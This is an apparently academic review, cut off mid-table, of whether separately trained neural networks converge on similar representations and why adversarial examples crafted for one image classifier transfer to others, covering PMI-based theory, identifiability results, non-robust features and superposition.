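The objection applies to the claim that models recover the structure of reality itself. Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis can also be read more modestly, as the claim that models converge on the same statistics of the observations they learn from. Huh and colleagues allow for this reading when they write that an "event" in their theory may be no more than a label that links observations. On this reading, the dispute is about measurement, and each position has a weakness.

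| Claim | Measure | Result | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues: capable models converge on one model of reality | Neighbour overlap, $k=10$, 1,024 image-caption pairs | Rises with capability, up to 0.16 | Ten neighbours out of 1,024 test only coarse agreement |
| Gröger and colleagues: they converge on local neighbourhoods only | Calibrated CKA and neighbour overlap, 204 model pairs | Correlation with capability falls from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and stays near 0.85 for overlap | Calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the CKA trend |
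| Koepke and colleagues: vision and language share only coarse structure | Neighbour overlap with up to 15 million pairs | Falls from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$, but is stable when $k$ grows with the collection | A larger collection at a fixed $k$ is a stricter test |
| You and colleagues: models converge on relations, much less on distances | Shared neighbours and spanning-tree links, with and without matching distances | Relations converge at both scales, and the trend flattens when distances must match | About 88% of the shared tree links are nearest-neighbour links |
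| Shi and colleagues: the studies apply criteria of different strength, and global convergence is open | CKA at fixed layers and as a maximum over layers | The calibrated trend keeps its sign at fixed layers | The trend can reverse with a different treatment of extreme activations |

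## Why separately trained networks might converge

Even critics of the Platonic representation hypothesis find more agreement between models than chance would produce. The proposed explanations for this agreement rest on different assumptions and predict different kinds of similarity.

### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues start from a general description of training:

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}(f,x)] + \mathcal{R}(f)$$

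Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions the architecture can compute, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on an example, and $\mathcal{R}$ is an optional penalty on complicated solutions. Each creates pressure towards convergence.

The first pressure toward convergence comes from the number of tasks. Any network that solves ten tasks also solves the first five of them, so adding a task or training example can shrink the set of solutions but never enlarge it. A single modern objective arguably contains many tasks. For example, a masked autoencoder has a new reconstruction problem for every random mask.

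The argument also depends on a weaker premise, that the remaining solutions resemble one another. Tasks constrain a network's outputs directly but its representation only indirectly. If each task has its own linear layer on top of a shared representation, those layers can compensate for any invertible linear transformation of the representation, however many tasks there are. Adding tasks narrows down what information the representation must contain, but doesn't determine how it arranges the inputs. Huh and colleagues exempt systems with one narrow purpose from the argument, because these systems may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

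The second pressure comes from capacity. If a best representation exists, a larger set $\mathcal{F}$ is more likely to contain it, so two large networks should both learn it where two small ones would learn different approximations. But a larger set also contains more of the other functions that fit the training data, so capacity on its own could make networks less alike. The argument also assumes that different objectives have similar optimal solutions, which is in doubt when comparing a model like DINOv2 with one like CLIP.

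The third pressure, simplicity, is meant to explain why networks would converge when many solutions fit the data. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend towards simple fits, and that larger networks do so more strongly. This tendency may come from explicit penalties such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small, or from training itself. It produces convergence only if the same solution is simple for different networks. That is doubtful across architectures, since a transformer has to learn the local processing that is built into a convolutional network. The simplest fit may also fail to reflect the world, as in the stitching experiments, where one network classified images by a single coloured pixel.

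### What an ideal contrastive learner represents

The three pressures do not specify what networks converge to. Huh and colleagues offer one candidate, which they derive for an idealised world made up of discrete events. Each event produces observations, such as a photograph or a sentence. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that observations $a$ and $b$ occur close together in time. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations, a share $p$ of them drawn from $P(a,b)$ and the rest put together at random, and has to tell the two kinds apart. The best possible estimate of the log odds that a pair is genuine is

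$$\log\frac{p\,P(a,b)}{(1-p)\,P(a)\,P(b)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}}_{\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. It is positive if two observations occur together more often than chance and negative if they do so less often. If the learner computes its log odds as the inner product of two representations, then at the optimum

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \mathrm{PMI}(a,b) + c$$

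The loss that SimCLR uses has an optimum of the same form, apart from a scale factor.

Suppose the only events are sun and rain, and consecutive observations are sun–sun with probability 0.4, rain–rain with probability 0.4, and sun–rain and rain–sun with probability 0.1 each. Sun and rain then each have a probability of 0.5, so PMI is $\ln(0.4/0.25) = \ln 1.6 = 0.47$ for a matching pair and $\ln(0.1/0.25) = \ln 0.4 = -0.92$ for a mixed pair.

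No two vectors have exactly these inner products, because vectors with a squared length of 0.47 cannot have an inner product below −0.47. With the constant $c = 0.22$, the inner products become 0.69 and −0.69, which a single neuron can produce with an activation of 0.83 for sun and −0.83 for rain.

Suppose one learner sees photographs of the weather and another reads the words "sun" and "rain". If each event has exactly one photograph and one word, both learners have the same four probabilities and get the same PMI. Their constants may differ, but these cancel in the distances. The squared distance between sun and rain is $2(0.47 + 0.92) \approx 2.77$ for both learners, even though they share no observations.

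Huh and colleagues illustrated the idea with colours. They counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 images, then arranged the colours in three dimensions to match their pointwise mutual information (PMI). They also arranged 20 colour words in three dimensions using two language models' representations. Both arrangements roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they compared only a few colours by eye, after rotating and rescaling the arrangements to fit.

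### Where the derivation breaks

The proof requires each view of the world to be one-to-one, because only then do the observations have the same probabilities as the events. Suppose that red balls and blue balls each make up a quarter of all observations and grass makes up half. A red ball occurs with grass with probability 0.2, and a blue ball with probability 0.05. The learner that sees photographs obtains a PMI with grass of $\ln(0.2/0.125) = 0.47$ for red balls and $\ln(0.05/0.125) = -0.92$ for blue balls. If both colors are captioned only as "a ball", the learner that reads the captions obtains $\ln(0.25/0.25) = 0$, as if balls and grass were unrelated.

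As expected, the caption learner does not distinguish between the balls, but its similarity between balls and grass matches neither of the photograph learner's values. More training data would not remove this mismatch, because both learners are already at their optimum.

A further premise is that inner products can reproduce the PMI of every pair. Huh and colleagues prove this under a smoothness condition. In their proof, different events never occur together more often than chance, and their PMI values all lie within a narrow range $\delta$. Each of the $N$ events must also satisfy

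$$\frac{P(z_i \mid z_i)}{P(z_i)} \ge e^{N\delta}\rho_{\min}$$

where $\log \rho_{\min}$ is the lowest PMI. With 100 events and $\delta = 0.1$, the factor $e^{N\delta}$ is already about 22,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Huh and colleagues, who call it somewhat strict, expect that it can be relaxed. Still, dogs and leashes do occur together more often than chance, so the proof does not cover a world like ours.

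Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise four objections:

- **Data.** The PMI may differ between datasets and between modalities.
- **Dimensions.** Representations typically have at most 4,096 dimensions, while the PMI table covers billions of observations. Inner products can match it only if the table has a much simpler structure than its size suggests, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that it does.
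- **Temperature.** CLIP also learns the constant that scales its similarities. This changes the optimum, which no longer has the PMI form.
- **Generality.** It is unclear what PMI has to do with language models or with image models that are not contrastive.

The first objection applies even to two contrastive models trained on the same photographs. SimCLR trains on pairs of crops, and CLIP trains on pairs of images and captions. These pairs have different probabilities, so the derivation gives no reason to expect the two models to learn the same similarities.

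### Two contrastive objectives with different optima

Shi and colleagues compared two learners that saw the same pairs but minimised different contrastive losses. One used a SimCLR-type loss, and the other used the spectral contrastive loss, whose optimum depends on the ratio $P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))$ instead of its logarithm. In the weather example, this ratio is 1.6 for a like pair and 0.4 for an unlike one.

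They prove that, as the amount of data grows, both learners come to agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. If $D$ is a squared distance in the first learner and $t$ is the temperature, the second learner's squared distance is

$$g_t(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

At $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The order stays the same, so the learners have the same nearest neighbours, but their CKA remains below 1 no matter how much data they receive. Two objectives can therefore produce the pattern the Aristotelian hypothesis describes even though both learners capture the same relation between inputs.

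Learners needed a great deal of data to agree exactly on the order. With eight test inputs, none of the 96 pairs of learners agreed fully at $2^{28}$ examples (about 270 million), but 94 did at $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion).

Ordinary networks did not behave this way. Shi and colleagues trained networks with the two losses on up to 500,000 images from CIFAR-5m, a much larger synthetic version of CIFAR-10. All 64 pairs failed the test for matching nearest neighbours. If the theorem described these networks, a curve like $g_t$ would convert one network's distances into the other's. In a check where the theorem held exactly, the best-fitting curve removed all of the difference that a straight line left over. For these networks it removed only 15 per cent, so most of the disagreement between them must have another cause.

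### When equal outputs force equal representations

Identifiability theorems start from the outputs and ask how much freedom they leave in the representation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that choose among possible answers $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}$$

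In a classifier, $f(x)$ is the last hidden layer and $g(y)$ holds the output weights for class $y$. In a language model, $y$ is the next token. Some contrastive models also have this form.

Suppose two such models, $(f,g)$ and $(f',g')$, give the same probabilities for every input. Dividing the probabilities of two answers $a$ and $b$ cancels the sum, and taking logarithms gives

$$(g'(a) - g'(b))^\top f'(x) = (g(a) - g(b))^\top f(x)$$

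If the representations have $M$ dimensions, $M$ such pairs of answers give $M$ equations. Collecting the differences as columns of matrices $L'$ and $L$ turns these into $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x) = A f(x) \quad\text{with}\quad A = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top$$

and the two representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

The requirement that the matrices be invertible is called the diversity condition, and it can hold only if there are at least $M + 1$ possible answers. Language models easily have enough. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet does not, because it has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer and only 1,000 classes.

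The theorem covers only the last layer. Because it allows stretching, it predicts that the representations are interchangeable in use, but not that they have the same geometry. It also doesn't explain why two models would have the same outputs, and it can't be used to compare models that choose among different kinds of answers.

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely real training approaches this limit. Retrained copies of a contrastive model on CIFAR-10 became more linearly similar as training went on, as the amount of data increased, and as the hidden layers grew from 64 to 8,192 neurons. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more similar to each other than earlier layers were, in line with the theorem.

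#### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Trained networks never have exactly equal outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar representations in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They measure how much the outputs differ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of the first model's probabilities to the second's, weighted by the first model's probabilities.

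KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely answers, so two models can be very close by that measure and still represent an input differently. Suppose one model gives a photograph probabilities of 0.999 for dog, 0.0009 for wolf and 0.0001 for spaceship, and another swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.0018. But the proof by Roeder and colleagues relies on log ratios, and the log ratio of wolf to spaceship changes from 2.2 to −2.2, which means the first model places the dog nearer to wolves than to spaceships and the second does the reverse.

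Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models on this principle by reordering the classes in one model of each pair. They then lengthened the output vectors $g(y)$ to make both models more confident.

| Length of the output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The outputs became almost identical while the representations remained unrelated. The same kind of reordering occurred in ordinary training. In one CIFAR-10 network, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in a retrained copy they lay between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The layer compared had two neurons, which forces the ten classes into a ring. The KL divergence between the networks' outputs was about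 1.1, which is not small. The example therefore shows that networks can perform equally well with different representations, but it does not show that networks with nearly equal outputs can have different representations.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between outputs, based on how log probabilities vary across inputs and answers. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity between the representations is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 1 means unrelated. With 512 dimensions, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.001, so it is uninformative for the CIFAR-10 networks, which had a distance of 1.55. On a simple artificial task, however, wider networks were more similar to each other in both outputs and representations, which fits the capacity argument.

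### How training chooses among equal solutions

If many representations can produce the same outputs, convergence depends on which one training finds. Shi and colleagues studied this in a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input $x$ to $Ex$ and reconstructs it as $WEx$. For any invertible matrix $V$, replacing $E$ with $VE$ and $W$ with $WV^{-1}$ changes the representation but not the reconstruction.

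In gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the encoding weights $E$ and decoding weights $W$ change, but the matrix $EE^\top - W^\top W$ keeps its initial value. For a single direction with one encoding weight $e$ and one decoding weight $w$, perfect reconstruction requires $ew = 1$. If $e^2 - w^2$ starts at 0, training ends at $e = w = 1$. If it starts at 3, training ends at $e \approx 1.82$ and $w \approx 0.55$, so the representation is 1.82 times as long in that direction as in the first case. With several directions, each random start produces its own pattern of stretching. More data does not remove this stretching, but weight decay does, because it penalises $e^2 + w^2$, which is smallest at $e = w = 1$ when $ew = 1$.

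Experiments on the autoencoder were consistent with this. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs passed the tests for matching distances or nearest neighbours at any finite sample size. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. The runs without weight decay still came to share a subspace.

#### An exact result for deep linear networks

Weight decay is not the only way to single out a solution. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about networks of the form

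$$f(x) = M^O W_D \cdots W_1 M^I x$$

Training changes only the matrices $W_1, \dots, W_D$. The fixed matrices $M^I$ and $M^O$ represent the rest of the network and may differ between networks. Each network also receives its own version $Zx$ of the inputs, where $Z$ is any invertible matrix. This is a simple model of different modalities.

Practical training takes finite steps on small random batches, a procedure known as stochastic gradient descent. To a first approximation, this adds a term to the loss:

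$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\|\nabla \ell\|^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Among solutions with equal loss, training then prefers the one with the smallest gradients. The theorem applies to networks that reach this optimum in the limit of small $\eta$. Every layer of one network then has the same representation as every layer of the other, up to a rotation and a uniform rescaling, whatever their widths, depths and versions of the input.

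A two-layer network with no mixing between directions shows why the hidden representation does not depend on the version of the input. In direction $i$ the input is $z_i x_i$, the first layer multiplies it by $a_i$, and the second multiplies the result by $b_i$. For the output to be correct, $b_i a_i z_i$ must equal a target $v_i$. If inputs and noise have equal variance in every direction, the gradient term is a weighted sum of all the $b_i^2$ and all the $(a_i z_i)^2$. With each product fixed at $v_i$, this sum is smallest when $a_i z_i$ is proportional to $b_i$, and hence to $\sqrt{v_i}$. The hidden representation $a_i z_i x_i$ is then proportional to $\sqrt{v_i}\, x_i$, which does not contain $z_i$.

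Weight decay leads to a different solution here because it minimises $a_i^2 + b_i^2$, which gives $a_i = b_i = \sqrt{v_i/z_i}$ and a representation of $\sqrt{v_i z_i}\, x_i$. If one modality magnifies a direction by a factor of four, its representation in that direction is twice as long. So weight decay helps two autoencoders converge when they receive the same inputs, but prevents two linear networks from agreeing perfectly when they receive different versions of those inputs.

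In this theorem, the agreement comes from how training moves among the competing solutions, not from any of Huh and colleagues' three pressures. These solutions all compute the same function for the same task, so they are equally simple in that sense.

The result depends on conditions that practical networks rarely meet. Ziyin and Chuang list several factors that break it, including weight decay, gradient flow, features available to only one network, and training that stops before the global optimum. Transforming the inputs does not break it, but transforming the targets does, which matters for comparisons across objectives because a new objective usually means new targets. Bangachev and colleagues object that if all layers share one representation, the network amounts to a single layer, so the theorem leaves out whatever depth and architecture contribute. In real networks, early and late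 layers differ considerably.

#### Tests on ordinary networks

Shi and colleagues tested the autoencoder result on CIFAR-5m networks that end in a linear layer, and some of it carried over. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, distances and nearest neighbours agreed in all 96 pairs of networks. When the last layer was trained by something close to gradient flow, part of the difference between networks came from the starting weights.

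Other predictions failed. Shi and colleagues had expected networks trained without weight decay to agree unreliably on nearest neighbours, but at 250,000 images all 96 pairs agreed. They had also expected very small or balanced starting weights to make distances agree reliably, but this usually failed. Some factor outside the theorem makes the networks agree on neighbours, while a different one prevents their distances from agreeing.

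### Shared attributes as the common structure

Bangachev and colleagues propose that models agree because objects have the same attributes whichever model represents them. They build on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents an object as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes. Their model is

$$f(X) = A\,(Z(X) \odot M(X)) + \eta$$

where $Z(X)$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes object $X$ has, $M(X)$ gives the weight of each attribute, the columns of $A$ are the attributes' directions, and $\eta$ is noise. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Only $Z$ is the same for all models.

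If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular and the weights are equal, the similarity of two objects is roughly the share of attributes they have in common. Suppose each object has four attributes, and a dog shares three of them with a cat and none with a car. The dog's similarity is then about 0.75 to the cat and about 0 to the car. A model that gives more weight to "furry" than to "pet" would have different values, but the dog would still be much closer to the cat than to the car. On this account, good models should agree on close neighbours but differ in exact distances, which fits many of the measurements.

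Bangachev and colleagues tested each part on 30 sets of representations from text, image and image-text models:

- **Attributes.** They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and compared the latents instead of the original activations. Neighbour overlap usually rose, especially between images and text. Masked autoencoders, which had matched other models poorly, came much closer to them.
- **Bias.** Subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the vectors to length 1 raised the overlap for every pair of models.
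- **Noise.** Models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones. The overlap fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{frequency}}$, which is how the error of an average shrinks with more data. The trend persisted when they compared only words of one type or words that form a single token.

The first test may be flawed because the researchers discarded latents that were active for more than 10 per cent of inputs. Removing such common components may raise the overlap by itself, much as subtracting the average does. The account also assumes that all models pick out the same attributes and represent them as directions. It describes what models might share in more detail than the three pressures do, but doesn't explain why training should lead models to share it.

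### The world, the data or the habits of training?

Two networks might resemble each other for three reasons. The events they learn about may have the same structure. Their training sets may overlap or share quirks, since many come from the same websites. Or the networks may have similar architectures and training methods, such as transformer layers, augmentation and optimisers. Only the first reason supports the claim that networks converge on a representation of reality. Usama and Chang found high similarity between untrained language models, which shows that the third reason can have a substantial effect.

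Networks trained on artificial data can help separate these reasons, because the researcher controls the structure of the data. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial languages generated from tree-shaped grammars. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and so on for four levels, giving sentences of 16 tokens. Two languages share the rules at the upper levels, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and symbols at the lower levels, which stand for wording. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same upper tree but no tokens in common.

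Doshi and colleagues trained separate transformers on the two languages and compared how they represented translated sentences. A sentence and its translation had similar neighbours in the networks' middle layers and much less similar ones near the input and output. The more levels the languages shared, the more similar the networks were.

The optimal procedure for predicting the next token in such a language explains this pattern. It works up the tree from the words to the meaning, then back down to the next word, so the shared part comes in the middle. Doshi and colleagues built networks that follow this procedure exactly, and the similarity between these networks varied across layers in nearly the same way. The theory also implies that similarity between languages should increase when whatever can be predicted from the previous layer is removed from each layer, and it did in real language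 models.

The two networks had no training sentences in common, so overlapping data cannot explain their similarity. Architecture alone cannot explain it either, because the architecture stayed the same while the similarity changed with the number of shared levels. But both networks were transformers trained in the same way, so the experiment does not show whether the result would hold for a different architecture or objective.

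A decisive test would vary the events, the data and the training habits separately. The three explanations make different predictions:

| Two networks with | Shared world | Shared data | Shared habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records of the same events, same training | Similar | Different | Similar |
| Separate records of the same events, different training | Similar | Different | Different |
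| Records of unrelated events, same training | Different | Different | Similar |

Doshi and colleagues' experiment, which used similar networks, belongs in the first row. For the third row, Ziyin and Chuang cite work in which models trained on unrelated data did not align. The second row is the most informative but has the weakest evidence. Comparisons of image models with language models come closest to this case, but most of these models are transformers, and the people who take photographs and write captions tend to notice the same things.

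Even similarity in the second row would be ambiguous, because two datasets can misrepresent the world in the same way. The PMI derivation shows how data can mislead, since its probabilities are those of the training data. If a photographer preferred changeable weather, the probabilities in the sun and rain example could become 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The squared distance between sun and rain would then fall from 2.77 to 0.81, although the weather itself had not changed. Researchers could test the effect of such biases by training networks on two records of the same events with opposite biases, then making both the networks and the datasets larger. The networks' representations should grow more alike if they are converging on the world, but remain different if they are converging on the statistics of their data.

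## Why an adversarial example made for one network fools another

Adversarial transfer occurs when an image altered to fool one network causes a second network to make the same mistake. The two networks may rely on the same features, which would suggest convergent learning, or they may compute similar functions in different ways. Most of the evidence comes from pairs of supervised classifiers, which share a training objective.

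### Early findings

Adversarial examples can transfer between networks that share no training images. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Examples made for one network fooled the other 5.9 per cent of the time in one direction and 8.2 per cent in the other, compared with slightly more than 2 per cent for random noise of similar size. With larger perturbations, these rates rose to 43 and 27 per cent, while the rate for noise stayed below 3 per cent.

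Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. They proposed that networks behave much like a linear classifier trained on the same data, so similar changes to the input fool them. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and a model designed to be less linear. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. The corresponding figure for the deep network and the less linear model was 54.3 per cent. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, two models would agree about 11 per cent of the time.

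However, a ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear only within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that a path in the adversarial direction crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. This contradicts the simplest form of the linear explanation. A weaker form could still hold if the network's slope changes little from one region to the next.

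*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the first large study of transfer on ImageNet, tested untargeted and targeted attacks separately. It used 100 photographs that three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all classified correctly. Untargeted examples made for one of these networks fooled each of the others 61 to 95 per cent of the time. Sharing an architecture gave little advantage, since examples made for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 about as often as those made for the larger ResNets did. Targeted examples made for a single network almost never produced the chosen label in another, but they transferred much more often when the attack was designed to fool several networks at once.

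Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other. Adversarial examples can still transfer between such networks if the perturbation is large, because even a small overlap between the gradients can then be enough. Suppose the target network is roughly linear near the image and a perturbation of length $r$ in its most vulnerable direction would fool it. In a direction with cosine $c$ to that one, the perturbation must have length $r/c$, which is ten times as long for $c = 0.1$. This fits their finding that perturbations that changed pixel values by less than 2 out of 255 on average fooled the source network but transferred poorly, while the ones that transferred successfully changed them by about 23.

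### Shared non-robust features

The best-known explanation of transfer is that networks learn the same fragile features from their data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature more broadly than most work on representations, as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image. They consider two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and scale every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

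$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push this second average below zero. Suppose an attacker can lower $y \cdot f(x)$ by 0.5 on any image. An average of 0.8 then falls to 0.3, and the feature still points to the correct class, but an average of 0.2 falls to −0.3, and the feature points to the wrong one.

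Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, robust or not. If the data contain many useful but non-robust features, separately trained networks are likely to learn some of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses such a feature should then fool every network that relies on it.

#### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that appear to have the wrong labels:

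1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, choose another class and add a small perturbation that makes the classifier output it.
3. Label the altered image with the new class. A dog that the classifier now calls a cat gets the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

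In one version the new class was random, and in the other each class had a fixed replacement, such as cat for every dog. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had a length of 0.5, which averages about 2 out of 255 per pixel value.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and given its label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
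| Perturbed towards a fixed replacement class and given its label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed replacements is the stronger evidence. A network that learned from the visible content would label every real dog a cat and get almost every test image wrong. To reach 43.7 per cent accuracy, it must have learned what the perturbations have in common with real images of the new class.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains how some of the accuracy could come from robust features when the labels are random. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label, but perturbing each image towards its new label restores a correlation of about 0.1, from which a network could learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust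 features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 per cent accuracy in the random version. Robust features cannot help in this way with fixed replacements, because the feature of a dog labelled "cat" moves only from −1 to −0.9 and still misleads the network.

The experiment shows more than the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature requires, because the definition also covers features whose useful part is robust. One example is the sum of a robust feature, such as fur, and a quantity unrelated to the label but very easy to change. The sum predicts the label and an attacker can reverse it, so it meets the definition. Engstrom and colleagues reply that such features could not have produced their result, because the perturbation would have changed only the useless part. Fur would have stayed tied to the wrong label, and the new network would have failed on real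 images.

Another objection is that the new network may just have copied the old one, since the old network determined the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the result also holds when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be recovering the old one's weights. It may still be copying the features that the old network used, but their hypothesis predicts this.

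In a further experiment on transfer, Ilyas and colleagues made a relabelled training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five other architectures on it. The better an architecture then did on unaltered images, the more often examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of that architecture. This would be expected if both results depend on how readily an architecture learns the ResNet-50's non-robust features. But the experiment covered only five architectures, and the correlation could have another cause, such as an architecture's general similarity to the ResNet-50.

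A network's vulnerability depends on its training data as well as its training method. Ilyas and colleagues used a network trained to resist attacks to build a new training set. They started from unrelated images and altered each one until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust network's last hidden layer as a chosen training image. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the altered images, with the chosen images' labels, was fairly robust. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

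All of these networks were supervised classifiers, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) extends the question to other training objectives.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

If every adversarial example reversed a shared feature, nearly all of them should transfer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that do not. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source, along with ten more ResNet-18s that differed only in their initial weights. He then looked for a perturbed image $x$ that minimises

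$$L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $L$ is the classification error, $f$ is the source, the $f_i$ are the ten other networks, $y_{\text{targ}}$ is the attacker's chosen label and $y$ is the correct one. The first term moves the source towards the chosen label, and the second keeps the other networks correct.

Nakkiran tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that he had not used to make them. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed replacement labels, training a new network on the perturbed images and testing it on unaltered ones.

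| Attack | Fools the source | Fools a new network with the same label | After relabelled training: correct class | After relabelled training: replacement class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, limit per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, limit on total length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

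His examples fooled the source network almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new one. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the real classes. It learned to match the visible content to the replacement label, and gave most test images that label. So a network has some weaknesses that it doesn't share even with networks of the same architecture, data and objective, as well as some that it does. Ordinary attacks find many of the shared ones, perhaps because following the gradient towards "plane" tends to add features common in real plane images, such as a blue background.

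Targeted examples from an ordinary attack transferred far more often in Nakkiran's experiment than in Liu and colleagues' study. The difference is less surprising given that Nakkiran's networks shared an architecture and had only ten possible classes.

He also showed that a network can be fragile even when its data contain no fragile features. Each image was entirely black or entirely white with slight pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier can resist any perturbation of up to 0.9 on such images. But when he trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted even the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass over the data, the network was robust.

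Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. They argue that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, because a network could learn nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer. When they added his data to their comparison of the five architectures, the new point fell on the same trend line. Nakkiran chose the perturbations so that other networks would stay correct, which partly explains why they did not transfer to similar networks. The failed relabelling test is more informative because he did not choose them to prevent a network from learning from them.

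### Interference between features in superposition

The non-robust-feature account locates the cause in the data and leaves open how networks represent fragile features. A newer proposal is that fragility comes from superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. The directions of these features cannot all be at right angles. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, then reading feature $j$ from the layer gives

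$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is usually small because only a few features are active on any ordinary image. But an attacker can make it large by slightly activating many features. If 100 features each have an inner product of 0.05 with the direction for "cat", raising each by 0.1 adds 0.005 per feature, or 0.5 in total. The network then responds as if the image contained part of a cat, although none of the changes had anything to do with cats.

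Interference between features would make adversarial examples transfer if networks arranged their features similarly, because the same small changes would add up in the same way. Interference depends only on the inner products between feature directions within a network, which a rotation preserves, so the directions need not match across networks.

#### Toy networks

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this on small linear networks. Each input contains evidence for several classes. The network compresses the input into fewer hidden neurons than there are classes, then has to identify the class with the most evidence. With seven classes and two neurons, for example, the network has to fit seven directions into a plane.

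Correlations in the data determined how freely the networks could arrange these directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds on three kinds of data and compared 45 pairs for each kind.

| Evidence for different classes | Arrangement across seeds | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
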